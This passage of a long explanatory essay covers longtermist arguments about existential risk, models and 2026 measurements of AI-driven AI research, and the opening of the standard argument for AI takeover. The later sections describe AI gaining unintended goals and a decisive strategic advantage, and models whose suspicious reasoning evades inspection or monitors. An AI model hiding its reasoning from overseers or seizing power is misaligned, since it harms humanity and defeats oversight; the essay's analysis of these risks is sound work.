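Bostrom considered this view in *Astronomical Waste*. A sudden extinction in 2003 would have cut about forty years from each of six billion lives, a loss he judged broadly comparable to the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction would be very important, but other causes could compete with it.

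Pointing out that future people will exist and have interests doesn't help much, because almost any act with large effects on the future changes who has children with whom, and when. Two different policies will eventually produce two different sets of people. Hardly anyone in either set would have been better off under the other policy, because they would not have existed.

Bostrom replied that some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, if medicine learned to stop ageing. Forecasts of technology have such a poor record that he thought nobody should put the chance below 1 percent. Each person could gain billions of years of much richer experience, so the stakes might be astronomical even for those alive today.

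But this reply makes speed more important, because someone who dies of old age the year before the breakthrough misses as much as someone who dies in a catastrophe. According to Bostrom, a utilitarian who counts all possible lives should always choose safety over speed, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the two against each other. Such a person could agree with rationalists about how dangerous superintelligence is and still want it soon.

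### If later centuries are dangerous too

Bostrom's calculation also assumes that people who avert a catastrophe gain the whole billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this fits badly with the belief that existential risk is high. His paper *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Each century also has the same probability of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

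v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the existential risk is 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries, because humanity probably won't last much longer than that. The future is worth nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and do nothing about later centuries. The gain is *fv*, whatever the level of risk. Higher risk leaves more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out. Cutting the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent is worth as much as cutting it from 2 percent to 1 percent. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one extra century in expectation.

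When the reduction is measured in percentage points, the gain is *fv/r*, so the same reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. With Bostrom's Earthbound population, *v* is 10⁹ lives. At a constant risk of 20 percent, his reduction of 10⁻⁸ saves an expected fifty lives instead of a hundred million.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, runs the same calculation in reverse. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century has to stay below about two in a million. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20 percent, so he thinks Bostrom's "small" reduction is actually gigantic. This seems a little unfair to Bostrom, because a reduction of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk would be small in any sense if later centuries were safe, although his argument does need them to be safe.

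The same correction changes cost estimates for actual projects. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its current level. They put the cost at between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved, using the highest of their three estimates of that risk and assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

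Thorstad tests several assumptions that might keep the value of reducing risk astronomical. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth nearly 50,000 present centuries when the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but 4.5 when it is 20 percent. If the value of a century stays constant, even a 90 percent cut in the risk of every future century at once is worth only 45 centuries when the risk is 20 percent.

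The *time of perils* hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, does help. It holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table shows how many centuries of human life a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth under this hypothesis, assuming a risk of 20 percent per century until the perils end.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
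|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but can expect a long and happy life afterwards. That person should spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. Someone facing the same daily risk for a year would almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

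Thorstad doubts that the perils will end quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument for a quick end is that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that pessimists blame most of the risk on new technology, not on consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it.

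In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission for LessWrong readers, who often expect superintelligence either to kill everyone or to make humanity much safer.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes risks such as asteroids, which remain for as long as humanity is exposed to them, from the risk of a transition. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, it may not have to face that risk again every century. A benevolent superintelligence might also remove other dangers. The author thinks there could be a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5 or 50 percent, the author called it a subjective judgment.

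Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, shows why averting a catastrophe can still be very valuable when the chance of later reaching near-zero risk is low. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is achievable and, if it is, a 10 percent chance that people who avert one catastrophe will reach it before something else kills them. Together these reduce the value of averting the catastrophe by a factor of a hundred. Bostrom's hundred million expected lives would become one million, which is still a lot for such a tiny reduction in risk.

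This seems a good answer to Thorstad's simple model, which treats the future level of risk as known. If people are uncertain about it, the possible futures with very low risk contribute most of the expected value. But as a commenter on the post pointed out, the case now also depends on a dangerous technology that could remove nearly every other danger. Someone who doesn't believe in superintelligence has much less reason to accept this. For AI risk, then, the argument for the value of survival depends partly on what AI will be able to do.

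### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Bentham's Bulldog also uses a much larger estimate from Bostrom, 10⁵² future lives. Even if that estimate has only a 0.01 percent chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ adds 10²⁸ lives in expectation. Many people who are comfortable with Gowers's calculation will distrust this one. If people should act on such calculations, they should pass up almost any good they could do today for a minuscule chance of affecting the far future. Philosophers call the willingness to accept gambles of this kind *fanaticism*.

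One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a society of a hundred billion people who are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. MacAskill and Assadi would not exchange a guarantee of that society for a gamble with a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something better, however good.

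They still see serious problems with a limit on how good a future can be. It makes the value of helping people today depend on how much happiness ancient societies or distant aliens have produced, which seems absurd. How bad a future can be also has no obvious limit, since one can always imagine more beings in agony. If only goodness is limited, and the limit is low, a very small chance of a hellish future could make human survival bad in expectation, which would hardly support maxipok.

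Defenders of work on AI risk can also reply that the probabilities are not tiny, since some of them think extinction is quite likely and lasting safety at least possible. This only partly answers the objection, because one donor's effect on a likely danger can still be close to 10⁻⁸. Bentham's Bulldog's appeal to infinite values doesn't help either. Another commenter noted that if a remote chance of infinite value makes one option infinitely good in expectation, the same is true of the alternatives, so the calculation no longer favours any of them.

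### The case that needs no future generations

Gowers's eight million lives are those of people who already exist, so they don't depend on any of this. All that matters is how likely AI is to kill them and how much anyone can do about it. Thorstad's *Three mistakes* cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving eight million lives would cost about $40 billion. A programme that reduced the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points for less would be a better buy than bed nets, even if future generations counted for nothing.

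Thorstad's results are compatible with this. In his simple model, halving this century's risk is still worth half a century of human existence, which is modest only compared with Bostrom's numbers. The condition in Gowers's sentence is hard to meet. Nobody can take 0.1 percentage points off a risk of one in a million, and even when the risk is high, it is hard to know whether a particular piece of research has reduced it.

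Counting only the people alive today doesn't support Parfit's comparison, however. Killing 99 percent of them would mean about 8.1 billion deaths, and killing the rest would add about 80 million, so extinction would be roughly 1 percent worse than the war with survivors. People who care only about the living have a strong reason to worry about AI killing everyone, but less reason to treat existential catastrophes as a separate category, and even less reason to worry about a comfortable stagnation that begins after their grandchildren are dead.

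### Is survival enough?

The most recent challenge to maxipok comes from people who accept that the far future matters enormously. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on whether to reduce extinction risk or to make the future better if humanity survives. MacAskill was a guest at the symposium announced in Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. That August, MacAskill's research organisation began publishing a series of essays on the question.

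Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best feasible future. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives an example with Surviving at 80 percent and Flourishing at 10 percent, which MacAskill says is close to his view. The expected value of the future is then 8 percent of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe raises this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points, and so does raising Flourishing to 12.5 percent. Making every surviving future as good as possible raises it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

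The factor of 36 compares complete solutions to both problems, and neither is available. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his position is that Flourishing is hard to improve, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

*Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of an action in a similar way. If P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future when that happens, the change in expected value is

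(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old)

An action's value has two terms, its existential impact and its effect on the futures in which humanity survives. A somewhat authoritarian world government that ends bioterrorism gains 1 unit on the first term and loses 5 on the second, but only the first counts under Maxipok.

Ignoring the second term would do little harm if all futures that avoid catastrophe were about equally good. That might be true if every decent civilisation eventually discovered the best way to live. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, partly because a permanent dictator could understand morality perfectly and not care, or could refuse to hear the arguments. They are agnostic about whether the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make every other future nearly worthless by comparison. Even if it is, dividing space among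 groups with different aims could produce futures of intermediate value.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, thought this last argument might support the opposite conclusion. With enough separate groups, the good and bad ones would average out, and nobody could do much to change the total. The priority would then be to survive until the groups separate.

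Another possible defense of maxipok is that only extinction has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against backups. They think some arrangement of values or power is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. They would therefore widen the focus to "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. Their examples include the legal rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

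Some replies to *Against Maxipok* defend maxipok as a rule of thumb. One commenter argued that a few cases of bad advice don't refute a heuristic unless another heuristic does better. The same commenter suspected that most permanent arrangements that rule out the best futures would leave humanity with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. Such arrangements would themselves be existential catastrophes, so anyone following maxipok would already try to prevent them. The dispute is partly about how large a loss has to be before it is "drastic". MacAskill counts only futures of close to zero value as failures of Surviving, so he would class a permanent future at 9 percent of the best as poor Flourishing, while the commenter would call it a catastrophe.

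Another commenter made a political argument for the narrower aim, that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. But even the narrower aim leaves people unsure what to do about AI. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* complained that maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk, when they can't agree whether to slow AI down or to press on and solve alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system.

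## How an intelligence explosion is supposed to work

The time people would have to correct a mistake with AI depends partly on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research. Those who expect an intelligence explosion think AI could improve extremely fast, because the research would produce better AI, which would then do further research.

A human researcher at an AI company thinks of a change to how a model learns, writes the code, tests it on the company's chips and studies the results. If the change works, it goes into the next model. Suppose an AI can do all of this as well as the researcher. The company can run thousands of copies day and night. They find improvements sooner than the human staff would, and the next model is smarter or cheaper to run. The company can then get more research out of the same chips, which leads to an even better model.

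Rationalists have long called this "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. In older posts the phrase often meant one program rewriting its own source code. By 2026 it usually meant a company's models helping to build their successors.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as a series of premises: people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI will lead to somewhat more intelligent AI, and that in turn will lead to AI far more intelligent than people. The last step requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows without limit. If the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain is only about 21 percent. The entry *intelligence explosion* on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister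 site for technical research, calls Chalmers's analysis very careful. It also describes a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who saw a substantial chance of an explosion within a hundred years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, estimates the growth of AI research effort. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. If AI and human researchers contributed equally at the start of a year, total research effort would be about 13 times as large by the end.

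That calculation takes the trends as given, although human researchers and a lot of new hardware produced them. An explosion through software alone would require AI to keep making itself more efficient without new chips.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

A simple model shows when this would happen. Let *I* be all the research done so far, and let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. Suppose that

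S = I^r

The exponent *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research, the speed of research is proportional to the level of software. In suitable units,

dI/dt = S = I^r

Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before it, because the easier discoveries come first. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the previous one. Doublings get shorter when *r* is above 1, but when *r* is below 1 they get longer, even though AI keeps improving and doing all the research.

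Here is how long software would take to improve if the first doubling took six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve 1,024-fold | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months | 321 months | No finite time |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 60 months | No finite time |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months | 38 months | 55 months |
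| 2 | 0.71 | 17 months | 20 months | 20.5 months |

An *r* slightly above 1 doesn't produce an overnight explosion. At 1.2, the second doubling takes more than five months and the tenth takes about two months. The difference between an *r* of 1.2 and one of 0.7 only becomes dramatic later, since a thousandfold improvement takes about three years at 1.2 and nearly 27 years at 0.7.

Software would not actually become infinitely good after 55 months. A chip can perform only so many operations per second, and any task needs some minimum number of them, so there must be a most efficient possible program. As software approaches that limit, further improvements become harder to find and *r* falls. If *r* starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero over a ten-billion-fold improvement, it is already below 1 by the time software is fifty times better, and each doubling takes longer than the last. An explosion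 in this sense is a temporary period of accelerating progress, and the practical question is how far AI advances before the acceleration ends.

### Chips and factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the software loop from two slower ones. AI could design better chips, which would run more AI to design the next chips. It could also help build and run the factories, power stations and mines behind chip production, and use the extra chips to expand production further. A company can install new software in a day, but a new chip design has to be manufactured and tested, and a chip factory takes years to build, at least with human builders.

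An *r* below 1 rules out an explosion through software alone, but progress could still be very fast if the number of chips grows, which the model above holds constant. If computing power grows steadily and research speed grows in proportion to it, software settles into steady exponential growth instead of slowing down. Its growth rate is r/(1−r) times that of computing power, so at r = 0.7, software would double more than twice for each doubling of the chip supply.

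In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers made a related argument in the report *From AGI to ASI* ("AGI" is AI of roughly human ability, and "ASI" is superintelligence). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) summarised it in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图*. If a company starts with a thousand human-level AIs and their number grows tenfold each year, it has a hundred million after five years. The report argues that these AIs, sharing knowledge and thinking a hundred times faster than people, would together amount to a superintelligence even if no single model ever surpassed a human. It also lists six obstacles that might prevent this.

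The loop would speed up some fields more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, with the largest speedups in mathematics and computer science. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. AI research falls somewhere in between. Its experiments are programs, but large ones can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

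### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimate *r* from past research by comparing how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast research input has grown. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power to reach the same level of performance. The best-known figure, from the research group Epoch AI, is for computer vision, the recognition of objects in images. Each doubling of research input in that field went with about 1.4 doublings of efficiency.

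That figure describes human researchers who got more chips every year, so it doesn't directly apply to AI researchers with a fixed supply. Davidson made a series of corrections and later used them in a Forethought paper with Tom Houlden on the size and speed of a software explosion.

| Correction | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models cleverer | 2.8 |
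| Companies also improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns diminish faster as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson's range for *r* runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with every proportional step in between equally likely, so the probability that *r* is above 1 is only about 58 percent. That figure depends on judgments for which there is little data. For the first correction, Davidson multiplied by 2, a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 throughout would lower the final estimate of *r* to about 1.

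Other estimates don't settle the matter either. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found an *r* of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually well documented. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges extend below it. The post also finds serious problems with the data, since nobody has a good measure of how much research went in or how much the software improved.

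More historical data of the same kind might not help much. The numbers of researchers and chips have grown together for years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. An experiment could give similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

### What could slow the loop down

#### Computing power for experiments

A thousand brilliant researchers who share one computer will spend most of their time waiting for it. Economists often describe such situations with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other. If *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour, and both matter equally at the start, the speed of progress is

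(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, a *ρ* of −1 means progress can never become more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers there are. When *ρ* is −0.4, the ceiling is nearly six times the original speed, and when it is −0.2, 32 times. When *ρ* is zero or above, there is no ceiling.

Davidson replied to this objection in another Forethought paper of 2025. The usual estimates of *ρ* come from industries such as manufacturing, where labour and machines may combine quite differently from the way they do in AI research. Better researchers choose more informative experiments, make fewer mistakes and learn more from small models. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. This last point is weaker than it looks, because the value of some discoveries is only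 apparent in the largest models, which companies keep making larger.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to try to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. In one version of their analysis, it could do so easily, which makes an explosion look feasible. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, it could hardly do so at all, which makes an explosion look very difficult.

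The same uncertainty affects how people interpret a company's figures. Anthropic reported that its staff were about four times as productive with its model Claude Mythos, but estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, disputes this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It puts the requirement at about a fivefold speed-up of research labour, and takes a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about eightfold. If progress rises as a power of labour speed, a true fourfold speed-up would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's assumption and 1.8 times on Redwood's. Redwood also doubts that the fourfold figure is right.

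#### Diminishing returns

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Sceptics often cite these diminishing returns as evidence against an explosion, but the simple model already assumes them. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software takes nearly 1.8 times as much research as the last, but progress still accelerates because the research force doubles each time.

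The research force grows by a factor of 2 while the difficulty grows by a factor of 1.8, and this small difference is the only source of the acceleration. If difficulty grew by a factor of 2.1 instead, each doubling would take a little longer than the last. Ideas getting harder to find therefore doesn't refute the argument. The dispute depends on how fast they get harder, and so on *r*, for which the estimates are poor.

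#### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does 90 percent of a job instantly and people do the remaining 10 percent at their old speed, the whole job goes only ten times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck once Claude wrote most of the code.

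One reply is that people can move to the remaining tasks and speed them up. AI may also learn to do them. People often cite choosing what to try next as a human judgment that will be hard to automate. Anthropic tested this by comparing Claude's choice with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, The Next Web reports.

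This is evidence that research judgment can improve, but choosing a good next step within a session is easier than deciding which problem to work on for the next six months. A software explosion needs AI to take over almost the whole process, including the parts nobody has a test for. Companies could also choose to keep people in the process, accepting slower progress so they can check the work.

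### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano on speed

Rationalists argued about most of this before anyone could measure it. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky expected that a small team might build an AI that passed a threshold, improved itself over weeks or even hours, and far surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many groups and to spread among them.

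Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one more to split, and grows rapidly if it causes slightly more than one. A small improvement in an AI could likewise take it across a threshold. He also argued from human evolution that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans build rockets.

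Hanson looked instead at earlier changes in economic growth. He estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Another such change might shorten the doubling time to weeks or months. He thought the most likely cause was computer copies of human brains. But he doubted that a single project could cause it alone. Innovation normally consists of many small improvements that firms buy, copy and learn from one another, so an AI in one laboratory would have to outdo the combined efforts of everyone else.

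This dispute rested on a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought a capable mind needs a vast store of knowledge and specialised skills, which takes a long time to collect and can be traded. Yudkowsky thought a few deep ideas about how to learn might account for most of a mind's ability. Modern language models partly support both views. A fairly simple general method produced their abilities, as Yudkowsky might have hoped, but it needed enormous amounts of human text and computing power, and several companies learned to use it within a few years of each other.

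Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), published by MIRI, asking how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. This is close to asking for the value of *r*. He admitted that the evidence was indirect and called for more careful models. He argued from human evolution that further brain growth had remained beneficial over millions of years, so returns to better thinking did not seem to fall off sharply near the human level.

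The paper also considers what would happen if chip designers themselves ran on the chips they designed. Suppose it takes them 18 months to double a chip's speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, and the one after that four and a half. All the doublings fit into three years. This assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought, which corresponds to an infinitely large *r*. Bloom and colleagues' finding about chip research shows that this assumption is far from the historical record.

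In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff more precisely, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy usually takes over twenty years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any economic growth in history.

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it. Many companies will have a strong incentive to use that earlier AI, so the world will already be changing quickly when the better one arrives. In response to the comparison with chimpanzees, he argued that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than for the ability to do science, so science could appear suddenly once other changes made it possible. AI companies are trying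 to make their systems useful at every stage, so those systems should gain such abilities more gradually.

The events of 2026 fit Christiano's argument better than Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with a sudden breakthrough. Partly capable AI came first, and several rich companies used it for their own research. But Christiano's test is based on world output, which is nowhere near doubling in four years. The takeoff could still be fast by his definition if AI research accelerates inside a few companies before the rest of the economy has time to adapt.

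### What AI was doing for AI research in 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much of this work AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track that share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget).

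According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic rated AI's role in its internal AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. Anthropic counts work as AI-led when AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Less than 1 percent of the work had reached this level in February. In August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work was completely autonomous.

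To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so an error shared by both models would affect the result. Such an error is less likely to explain the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, provided the company applied the same method to both months.

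The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If that 26 percent took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, assuming the figure reflects time spent. The actual gain could be larger because AI was also helping with most of the remaining work. In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

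METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, examined the company from the inside that autumn. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

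This is compatible with Anthropic's more modest statement. Suppose the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, and AI caused 60 percent of the increase. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.4, so AI made progress about 1.4 times as fast. More chips, more staff or a change in methods would account for the rest of the increase.

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together.

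Google came to a different conclusion about itself in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some components of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The phrase "end-to-end" matters because AI can make coding much faster without greatly speeding up the whole process of producing a new model.

By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu may have meant only that such help had become important, which is compatible with the October report, or the situation may have changed in the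 weeks between. The faster release schedule, which he partly credited to the same help, isn't enough to decide between these explanations, since a company can release models more often without each one being a bigger advance.

Public tests are becoming less useful for resolving such differences. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evidence on abilities relevant to AI research and reported that they were also becoming harder to measure. Even a perfect score would not show how much sooner a company could finish its next model with the AI's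 help. The companies hold the evidence that would show this, and *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes what they release as patchy and voluntary. It warns that people may be unable either to detect an intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance.

None of these measurements gives a value for *r*. While AI is taking over research from people, progress can accelerate because the total research force is growing. That would happen even at r = 0.7, but the acceleration would fade once AI was doing all the research and the supply of chips stopped growing. A twofold speed-up in 2026 shows that the loop has started, but not that it can sustain itself.

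*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. This rapid improvement in software makes a software-driven intelligence explosion more plausible. But the computing power used in the leading training runs was also growing about 4.5-fold a year, and a software-driven explosion would have to happen without such growth.

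People who study the subject closely disagree widely about timing. Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He notes that events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Erdil argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, before most of this evidence existed, that full automation of work was still decades away.

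## How an explosion could become an existential catastrophe

An intelligence explosion is a process, and an existential catastrophe is an outcome. AI research could speed up for two years, produce a superintelligence, and leave people healthier, richer and still in charge of their future. Anyone who expects an explosion to end in catastrophe therefore needs further premises. The standard argument has five:

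1. AI becomes more capable faster than people learn to oversee it.
2. The resulting system has goals that nobody intended.
3. It gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.
4. It has reason to kill people or push them aside.
5. Nobody can undo the result.

MIRI's staff published a short and a long version of this argument in 2025. The short version is *The Problem* (Bensinger and Howe, 2025), and the long one is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book and its online replies to critics in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and thought the case was vivid but not conclusive.

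MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene soon. If these five premises were the only route to extinction, each would have to be about 98 percent likely, given that the earlier ones hold, to reach 90 percent overall. If each were 80 percent likely, the chance that all five hold would be about a third, which is still alarming but much lower.

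### Capability outruns oversight

Engineers make a modern AI model by running a fairly simple procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. They can't tell from the finished numbers what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

Engineers can still watch what a model does, and companies train models to give answers that human raters like. Bensinger and Howe argue that this training fails once the raters can't follow the model's work. If a model designs a drug that no chemist understands, the chemists' approval shows only that the design looked good to them. Tools for looking inside a model help somewhat, but a company that rejects every model with signs of suspicious reasoning may end up selecting models whose suspicious reasoning is harder to detect.

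Bensinger and Howe also expect AI to pass quickly through the human range of ability. Their example is the board game Go, in which computers went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A commenter on *The Problem* called this example cherry-picked, since AI took much longer to cross the human range in chess, mathematics and programming. A defender of the essay conceded that its wording was hyperbolic and suggested "within just a handful of years" instead.

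This concession matters because AIs about as good as human researchers could do a lot of safety work in a few years. They could study alignment. Cheap, fast models could also read everything a more capable model writes and look for signs of plotting. The commenter estimated that a three-year period like this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that finding a problem is easier than fixing it, and that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. They add that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right, a claim Kraus considers rather bold. The claim is also in some tension with MIRI's hope that several generations of researchers might solve the problem if AI development stopped, because those researchers would have to recognise a correct solution too, although they would have much longer to learn how.

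### Goals nobody intended

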